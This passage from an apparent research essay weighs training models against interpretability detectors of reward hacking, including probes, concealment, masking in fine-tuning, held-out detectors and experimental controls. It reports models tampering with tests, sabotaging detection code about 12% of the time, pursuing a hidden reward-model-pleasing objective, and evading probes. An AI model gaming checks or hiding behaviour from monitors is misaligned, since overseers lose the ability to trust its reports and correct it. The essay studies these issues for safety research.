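Even if the direction φ stays the same, some hacks may stop activating it, because the reading φ·h also depends on the answer's activations h. Suppose φ doesn't change, but the reading for one kind of hack falls from 2 to 0.2. The cosine between the old and new directions is 1, yet a detector with a threshold of 1 now misses the hack. To check whether hacks still activate the direction, researchers would need to measure the readings on hacks they had identified in some other way.

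Experiments that train models against monitors have produced both honest behaviour and concealment. The risk critics describe is therefore real, but the experiments don't support the claim that such training always leads to concealment.

### Masking in ordinary fine-tuning

Training can also hide something when no detector is involved. Much of the evidence comes from older studies of how fine-tuning affects small models' existing abilities.

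Samyak Jain and colleagues, in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), used artificial tasks so that they knew exactly what each model had learned. In one, a small transformer learned to count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, and fine-tuning then taught it to count a different letter. The model stopped giving the first count but kept the ability. Removing a few neurons could bring it back, as could a little more training, which worked much faster than teaching the skill to a model that had never had it. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. They found similar effects in a language model trained on simple children's stories.

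A year later, Andrew Lee and colleagues found something comparable in preference training. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines how direct preference optimisation makes GPT-2 medium, a model with about 355 million parameters, less toxic. The multi-layer perceptrons in such a model produce their output as a sum over neurons,

output = Σ mᵢvᵢ,

where mᵢ is how strongly neuron i responds to the input and vᵢ is the vector that it adds when it does. Lee and colleagues used a toxicity probe to find neurons whose vectors promote toxic words. Preference training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.45 to 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the toxic vectors hardly changed, with cosines above 0.99 between the old and new versions. Many small changes elsewhere in the network had instead made the neurons respond less often. When the researchers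 scaled up the weights that activate seven of these neurons, the toxicity score went back up to 0.46.

This is an example of a direction that persists while the model's text activates it less. The text really was less toxic, so a low reading doesn't prove concealment, just as an unchanged direction doesn't disprove it. The more worrying result is that Lee and colleagues could easily restore the toxicity.

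In a later paper, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024), Yushi Yang and colleagues attributed only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to the dampened toxic neurons. The rest came from small shifts across many other neurons, including some that reduced toxicity by pushing the model away from it. Other neurons became more toxic. Developers may therefore not find a single place where training has masked a behaviour.

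Bruce Lee and colleagues then tested an idealised form of fine-tuning in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a model to imitate another model that had never learned the unwanted material. The imitator's answers changed as intended, but a few steps of further fine-tuning restored the old ability. When they instead trained a randomly initialised network on the outputs of a model that had supposedly unlearned something, the new network learned that model's behaviour without the hidden ability. The old ability therefore survived in the imitator because its starting weights already contained it, not because of the training target. Every policy likewise starts RLHF with weights that already contain its old abilities.

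These studies mostly concern a model's abilities, whereas reward hacking is a tendency. A coding model that has stopped hacking will still know how to edit a test file, and its developers will want it to, so a remaining ability doesn't by itself show that training has hidden the behaviour. The studies' more relevant finding is that the old behaviour is easy to bring back. If a policy stops tampering with tests but starts again after a short round of fine-tuning on something unrelated, the original training removed little of the tendency to tamper.

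The masking results also weaken the idea that training on outputs alone is the safe alternative. A model trained only on its behaviour can look better than it is, and its developers may not find out until they fine-tune it again.

### A detector kept for testing

If a model's behaviour can mislead developers, they need a check that isn't used in training. Many critics want to reserve interpretability for this purpose.

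A commenter on Nanda's post explains that developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check earlier steps in the causal chain, first its written reasoning and then its activations, but those who train on the activations have no earlier step to check. If the bad behaviour no longer shows up in the activations, the commenter writes, the obvious possibility is that the internals have become obfuscated too.

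Nanda replies that "internals" covers many different things. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for one concept may stop working while probes for others still work. He also doubts that developers would lose much. When he wrote in February 2026, he did not trust any existing lie detector. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in the reports it publishes with new models, and he considered those uses experimental and thought no important decision depended on them.

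The value of a second detector depends on whether it misses the same hacks as the first. In the earlier example, training on the detector left 20 hacking models among the 95 that passed. If a second detector still catches 90% of them, 2 hacking models remain among the 77 that pass, or about 3%. If it misses exactly the same hacks as the first, the share stays at 21%. Testing with two such independent detectors and training on neither would lower the share to about 1%, but the developer would have to discard half the models.

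Goodfire suggests dividing interpretability tools in a similar way. Training could use SAEs and related techniques, because its tools have to run at every step and so must use little compute. Testing happens once before release, so it can use slow, thorough methods such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model for a long time. Goodfire recognises that the two sets might not be independent. The most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they could all fail on a model that doesn't fit it. Goodfire is more hopeful about activation oracles, because they can in principle read more complicated representations.

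Nobody has shown that this split works, and Goodfire itself calls the possible solutions hypothetical. The meaning of a model's components can also drift during training and leave the tools out of date, which Goodfire lists as another unsolved problem. This drift could affect the tools reserved for testing as well.

Using a detector only for testing still causes some selection. Developers who find a problem change the training set-up and try again, so they gradually select for models that pass. This selection is much weaker than reinforcement learning, because it acts a handful of times per model instead of on thousands of rollouts per run. Developers can also investigate why a model failed before they change its training, whereas an automatic penalty is applied without that step.

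Nanda agrees with the critics that some uses are riskier than others. He worries little about using a model's internals to teach it to write tidier code or adapt to a user's language and culture. Training against reward hacking worries him more, since it might damage the ability to detect deception in general. A commenter objected to his warning against retraining the probe during the run, saying he gave no clear reason why a model that had once got past a probe would become unreadable to the next one. Nanda answered that each round of retraining adds pressure on the model to become unreadable to probes altogether, and that this will eventually break them.

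### The dispute over Goodfire

The argument became more heated in February 2026, when Goodfire announced its "intentional design" programme and new funding. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the company had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation.

One critic replied to Nanda that the complaint was about Goodfire's apparent plan to help frontier AI companies train on model internals for money, not about research as such. Another could not see how else Goodfire would make enough profit to justify its valuation.

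Nanda thought this would be a poor business plan. There are only about five potential customers, and he doubted any would pay more than about $25 million for methods they could rediscover themselves. An outside company also can't do the hardest parts, which are getting a method to run on a lab's systems and finding the settings that suit its model. He expected companies that fine-tune open models to be more promising customers. From talking to Goodfire, he was fairly sure that selling to frontier labs was not its main plan. The first critic called this a relief, but wanted to see who the customers turned out to be.

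Goodfire's founders acknowledged the danger in the interview, agreeing that "paranoia is a way of life" in alignment research. They defended the work by arguing that AI is advancing fast enough to justify exploring every possible way to understand and control it.

Nanda also offered the reassurance that frontier labs would find it very hard to fit model internals into their training software, so they would do it only for a large benefit. Commenters challenged this, and one estimated that adding a probe's reading to the reward would take at most a few days. Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying, though he still expected labs to resist the extra complexity. The concession matters because this version, a penalty on the reward, is the one that has since done well in the coding experiments.

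The commenter who defended held-out detectors was more worried about the burden of proof. This commenter argued that labs will use any technique that clearly helps with capabilities or deployment unless somebody has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and called this burden unreasonable and inverted. The commenter's example was a method that seems to solve reward hacking by training against an internal detector, with no held-out detector that anyone is confident in. Jiang and colleagues later reduced cheating with a strong probe penalty and had hidden tests and a separate judge to support their result, but a lab in a hurry might not wait for an equivalent check on the model's internals.

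Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily test for obfuscation even if Goodfire never did, and that they should make this a priority. But he would require stronger evidence for abandoning a technique. Critics would have to show either that the technique does not work and only breaks the evaluations, or that the interpretability it breaks was useful and important.

At least one large developer now follows a rule for written reasoning much like the one the critics want for activations. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that during reinforcement learning it hides its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, from automated graders. A grader that never reads the reasoning can't directly reward a model for making it look innocent. But the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer can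 still change the reasoning.

Nanda thinks it is easier to argue for protecting chains of thought than model internals, because anybody can read chains of thought and they are clearly useful. He wrote in February that, apart from probes that detect misuse, researchers hadn't yet shown that model internals are useful for anything important.

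## What evidence would show a real reduction

Both sides of this dispute make predictions about how often the policy hacks and about the detector's reading, which researchers can measure separately. Training can lower either without the other, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Detector signal falls | Detector signal persists |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking falls | Supports removal, if hacking also stays low in settings that training didn't cover | Supports a change in behaviour, but the detector may be tracking a remaining tendency or something other than hacking |
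| Hacking persists | Supports concealment, because the policy now evades the detector | The intervention failed, but the detector still works |

If both the probe's signal and the hacking persist, the result is disappointing but does the least harm, because developers can still see the problem. A high signal without hacking is the hardest case to interpret. The policy may still represent the hack as an option without choosing it, or the probe may respond to any mention of the tests. Harder problems would help separate these explanations, because a policy that still tends towards the hack should hack more often when honest solutions are scarce.

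A probe's average reading can fall because the policy hacks less or because the probe no longer detects its hacks, so the fall alone doesn't show a real reduction. Suppose a probe gives hacks an average reading of 0.9 and other answers 0.1, and the untreated policy hacks in 80% of its answers. The overall average is 0.74. After training, one policy hacks in only 5% of its answers, so its average falls to 0.14. Another policy still hacks in 80%, but the probe now gives those hacks an average reading of only 0.15, so the overall average also falls to 0.14. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to identify the hacks without the probe, such as with hidden tests, and then check the probe's readings on those hacks alone.

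### Where researchers look for the behaviour

A correct count of hacks can still mislead if researchers count them in the wrong place. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a clear example, though its central experiments tested behaviour, not internal signals. The researchers told a pretrained model about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be vulnerable. One trick was to exit the program early with a code that the grader counted as success.

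The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also started to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

The model then received ordinary RLHF safety training, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. It behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. Anyone who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked. More varied safety training, preventing the hacking, and inoculation prompting all helped.

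The researchers chose vulnerable environments and supplied the knowledge of the hacks, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. It does show that a test can miss a behaviour because the test's prompts are too similar to the training prompts. An internal penalty applied only to short coding answers could have the same problem, so researchers should also test the policy on longer tasks with tools.

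### The over-optimisation curve

RLHF with a learned reward model often has no hidden tests, but researchers can track both the proxy reward and a better measure of the true objective during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured both in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treating its score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimised a policy against them.

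As the policy moved away from the starting model, the true reward first rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. A larger α makes the true reward rise faster, and a larger β bends it down sooner. The slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is where ln d = (α − β)/β.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true reward peaks at ln d = 1.5, where d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20. At that point, the true reward is about 1.8 points above the starting model's. If the policy continues to a KL divergence of about 148, it loses the whole gain.

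Gao and colleagues link the coefficients to different faults in the proxy. Noise in the proxy makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, which affects α. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, but this stops being true once the policy writes far longer ones. In their experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed.

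An intervention that corrects such a rule should therefore lower β. If β falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106, and the gain at the peak rises from 1.8 to 3.1. The policy can then train for longer before the true reward starts to fall.

An intervention that only slows the policy's drift from its starting point leaves the curve of gain against KL divergence unchanged, but it can look as successful as one that reduces reward hacking. Suppose that after 400 steps the untreated policy has reached a KL divergence of 100, where its gain has fallen to 0.8, while a penalty has held another policy to a KL divergence of 25, where the gain is 1.8. The penalty seems to have more than doubled the gain, but stopping the untreated run early would have done the same. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary KL penalty acted like early stopping, although they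 caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Researchers should compare whole curves of true reward against KL divergence, not just the final scores. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the initial model, but it is an imperfect scale. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further by this measure than best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, and they advise against using it to compare different optimisation methods. A penalty based on the model's internal features could also increase KL divergence if the policy changes a lot just to lower the detector's reading. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward, so it makes sense to report both plots.

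Tests of internal methods should also compare them with collecting more preference data. If researchers split the same distance into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. At the original peak, four rounds would add about 2.5 points to the 1.8 from a single round. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, but did not test it.

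### Newer results on over-optimisation

In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues treat reward hacking as the breakdown of a correlation between proxy and true reward that held for the starting policy. Their theory supports measuring distance from that policy with χ² divergence instead of KL. The χ² penalty is much larger than the KL penalty for behaviour that the starting policy almost never shows. It gives a stronger baseline for judging internal methods than the usual KL penalty, and it needs no access to activations.

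The 2022 formula also doesn't say how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address this with a simplified model, in which the gain in true reward can never exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true reward across answers, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that an answer in the data is also a candidate for a new prompt. With p = 1 and a large KL budget, the gain is at most 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%.

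They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √ln M. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

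The ceiling applies to every method that learns about the true reward only from the comparisons, whatever proxy it builds. In this theoretical model, editing a reward model's features can bring it closer to the ceiling, but exceeding the ceiling requires new information, such as a researcher's judgement that a length feature is irrelevant. The labels used to train a probe are also new information, so researchers should ask whether those labels would have helped an ordinary reward model just as much. But the theoretical model assumes that one answer's reward gives no information about another's, whereas real reward models generalise between similar answers.

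Sometimes the true reward never rises, even early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy rewarded surface features of the answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero throughout. Early stopping can't help in a run like this because the true reward was never high.

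We should not expect a smooth curve when a policy finds a way to tamper with its own tests. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could actively manipulate the proxy, and warned that their formulas might break down for models that could. In the coding experiments, hacking often became the main behavior soon after the policy found a reliable exploit. A test on code should therefore count hacks directly.

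### A decisive experiment

A convincing experiment on code would compare training with the internal penalty to four other training conditions, using the same starting model, problems and number of steps.

| Comparison condition | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| No intervention, loophole open | The policy would not have learned to hack anyway |
| No intervention, loophole closed | Any remaining weakness at coding comes from the task or the model, not from the penalty |
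| Penalty from a random direction | Any penalty of the same size and frequency would have reduced hacking |
| Penalty from a judge that reads only the text | The activations contributed nothing that the text didn't already show |

Researchers should measure the hack rate with the loophole open and coding ability with it closed. The hack rate is always zero when the loophole is closed, even for a policy that has learned to hack, and a high score may come entirely from hacks when it is open. Researchers need both measurements because a policy that writes no useful code also has a low hack rate.

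Wu and Tang also tested the trained models on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Phi-4-mini scored 57.3% after training with the loophole and no intervention, 65.2% with the multiplicative version of Advantage Modification, and 68.2% after training without the loophole. The method recovered about 72% of the lost ability. Training without the loophole doesn't set a strict upper limit, though, since models trained with perfect hack labels did better than models trained without the loophole in the 2025 benchmark.

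The coding studies described here don't report the random-direction control. Wu and Tang used their control directions only to test detection, and didn't train a policy with penalties based on them. A penalty as strong as theirs, applied to an arbitrary half of the rollouts, would cancel much of the reward for both hacks and honest solutions, so hacking might stay rare only because the policy had learned very little.

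The random penalty has to match the real one throughout training. If the detector flags 40% of rollouts at step 50 and 5% at step 150, the random direction should too. Researchers should also try several random directions, because any single one could track something relevant, such as length.

The text-only judge should learn from the same labelled examples as the probe, and a flag from either should carry the same penalty for the policy. Otherwise the probe could do better because of better labels or a larger penalty.

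Researchers can compare the treated and untreated policies at the same KL divergence and proxy reward without extra runs if they save checkpoints during training. The proxy reward is the original score, before subtracting any penalty. With 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for format, a policy that always gets the format right and passes 20% of tasks averages 1.1 points. If the treated policy finishes training at 1.1, they can find the checkpoint where the untreated policy also averaged 1.1 and compare what share of each policy's passes were honest. If the treated policy's share is higher, the reason can't be that it optimised the proxy less.

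### Tests after training

Researchers should also test the policy on loopholes that were closed during training. If the policy could overwrite the test function during training, they could test it in an environment where it can instead read the expected answers from a file or return an object that compares equal to everything. This checks whether the policy has merely learned to avoid one exploit. But a low hack rate is weak evidence if the policy never finds the new loophole. Researchers should therefore run the same test on the untreated policy, and if it doesn't hack either, they need a more obvious loophole.

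Researchers can use a detector that played no part in training to check whether the remaining hacks have become harder to detect. They must also avoid using it to make decisions, such as how strong to make the penalty. If the policy has almost stopped hacking, there may be too few hacks to test the detector on, but researchers could instruct the policy to overwrite the tests and see whether the detector catches it. A hack the policy performs on request may look different internally from one it chooses itself, so a high reading would be only partial evidence that the detector still works.

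The last test is to remove the penalty, continue training with the loophole open, and count the steps until hacking returns. If a treated policy starts hacking again within 10 steps, far sooner than an untreated one first finds the loophole, the penalty probably left most of the tendency in place. If it takes about as long as a model that trained with the loophole closed, it is behaving as though it had never learned the hack. That model is a better comparison than the starting model because it has had similar practice at legitimate solutions, which could by itself delay hacking.

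How to interpret this test depends on when the penalty began. In the 2025 benchmark, the probe penalty applied from the first step, so policies trained with it had hardly any hacking to unlearn, and their low hack rates are evidence that the penalty prevented hacking. To test whether it can also remove hacking, researchers would have to let a policy learn the hack before introducing the penalty.

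### How many runs are enough

Most runs in the 2025 benchmark either stayed almost free of hacking or rose to a high rate of it, so the number of runs matters more than the number of answers sampled from each. Sampling a thousand answers from one trained model gives a precise hack rate for that model, but little evidence of the rate that training with another random seed would produce.

Three seeds per condition are too few for a two-sided Fisher's exact test to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, even if all three untreated runs hack and none of the three treated runs does. If the treatment had no effect, any three of the six runs were equally likely to be the ones that hacked. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six, and only two of them put all the hacking runs in one group, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four seeds per condition there are 70 combinations, and the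 same pattern gives a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029.

Less perfect results need many more runs:

| Runs that hack, first condition | Runs that hack, second condition | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.029 |
| 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1.00 |
| 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.21 |
| 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.033 |

In the benchmark, the result was 0 of 3 for the probe penalty and 1 of 3 for probe screening. That difference alone is no reason to prefer the penalty, although the results across all the detectors also favor it.

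A few successful runs in a row are also weaker evidence than they seem. A method that fails in 63% of runs will still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time, so three successes can't rule out a failure rate that high at 95% confidence. Ten successes without a failure rule out rates above about 26%, and it takes 59 to rule out rates of 5% or more.

Running ten seeds for each of the five conditions is affordable for small models. A run with a probe cost about $60 in the 2025 benchmark, so all 50 runs would cost around $3,000. A developer training a frontier model may be able to afford only one run, in which case the evidence that a method works reliably will have to come from smaller models. Tests after training also become more important, because they can reveal a failure in that particular run.

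### Audits with a known answer

All of these tests assume that researchers can recognise a hack. They can check this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective that was a form of reward hacking. They first trained it on documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases without revealing that it was doing so. The model also exploited some of the biases left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

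Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data and cleverly chosen prompts. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. With only four teams, we can't say how much each method contributed. But the researchers knew the objective, so they could check each team's answer, which isn't possible with a model whose real tendencies nobody knows.

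An audit like this could test for concealment directly. In one proposed experiment, researchers take a set of models with planted behaviours and train them against one of several detection methods. They then measure how much the behaviours decrease and how much worse the other methods become at detecting what remains. The set should also include models with nothing planted, because otherwise a method that flags every model would seem perfect.

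Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. A model trained on many documents about reward-model biases probably has unusually clear internal features for those biases, whereas a policy that finds a loophole by chance during reinforcement learning may not have such clear features for it. Detecting a planted behaviour in an audit therefore shows that a detector can work, but not that it will work on an exploit nobody anticipated.

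### Separate tools for training and testing

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) uses a hypothetical example to show the value of keeping a detector out of training. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and 10% of them work. The developer also has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. If the developer trains against the test, every model will probably pass, and a given model will still have around a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

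Training new models until one passes is expensive, because only 18% pass and the developer has to train between five and six on average. The approach also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, and a commenter on the post expects them to be strongly correlated. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. The developer will eventually get a passing model either way, so the chance that it is aligned goes back to 10%. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. Developers should therefore report how many models failed before one passed.

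*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some proxies for alignment are more useful in training and others in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly, though tentatively, favours training on some proxies and keeping others for evaluation. In both, which proxies to hold back is an empirical question.

Goodfire proposes keeping some tools, such as activation oracles and automated investigators, for testing only. If developers do this, researchers can measure before training how often the testing tools miss the same hacks as the training tools. Suppose detector A is used for training and detector B for testing, and each misses 100 of 1,000 known hacks. If their errors are independent, B catches about 90 of the 100 that A misses. If they miss 80 of the same hacks, B catches only 20. Training against A favours the hacks that A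 misses, so B's catch rate on those hacks is a much better guide to its value for testing than its overall rate of 90%.

This estimate is probably optimistic, since training may lead the policy to hacks that aren't in the sample. Researchers should therefore measure the overlap again on any hacks they find after training.

Different tools can miss the same hack if they share an assumption, such as that a single direction in the activations separates hacks from honest answers. Suppose two numbers in the activations are both 1 or both −1 when the policy hacks, and have opposite signs when it is honest. If all four combinations are equally common, each number averages zero for hacks and zero for honest answers. The difference between the averages then gives no direction, and a linear probe does no better than chance at ranking hacks above honest answers. Someone using only these two tools might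 conclude that the activations contain no information about hacking, even though the product of the two numbers identifies every hack. A nonlinear detector such as an activation oracle could learn this pattern.

Goodfire is optimistic mainly because it expects automated investigators to become very capable. But an investigator that relies mainly on SAE features would miss much of what those features don't capture, however well it reasons. It would be a more independent check if it could also run the policy on new tasks, search the training data and edit activations to see how behaviour changes. An activation oracle is itself a trained network, so it may answer badly about behaviour unlike its training examples. Before relying on either tool, developers could test it on models that contain planted hacks and have already been trained against the SAE-based detector, and count how many of the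 hacks it finds.
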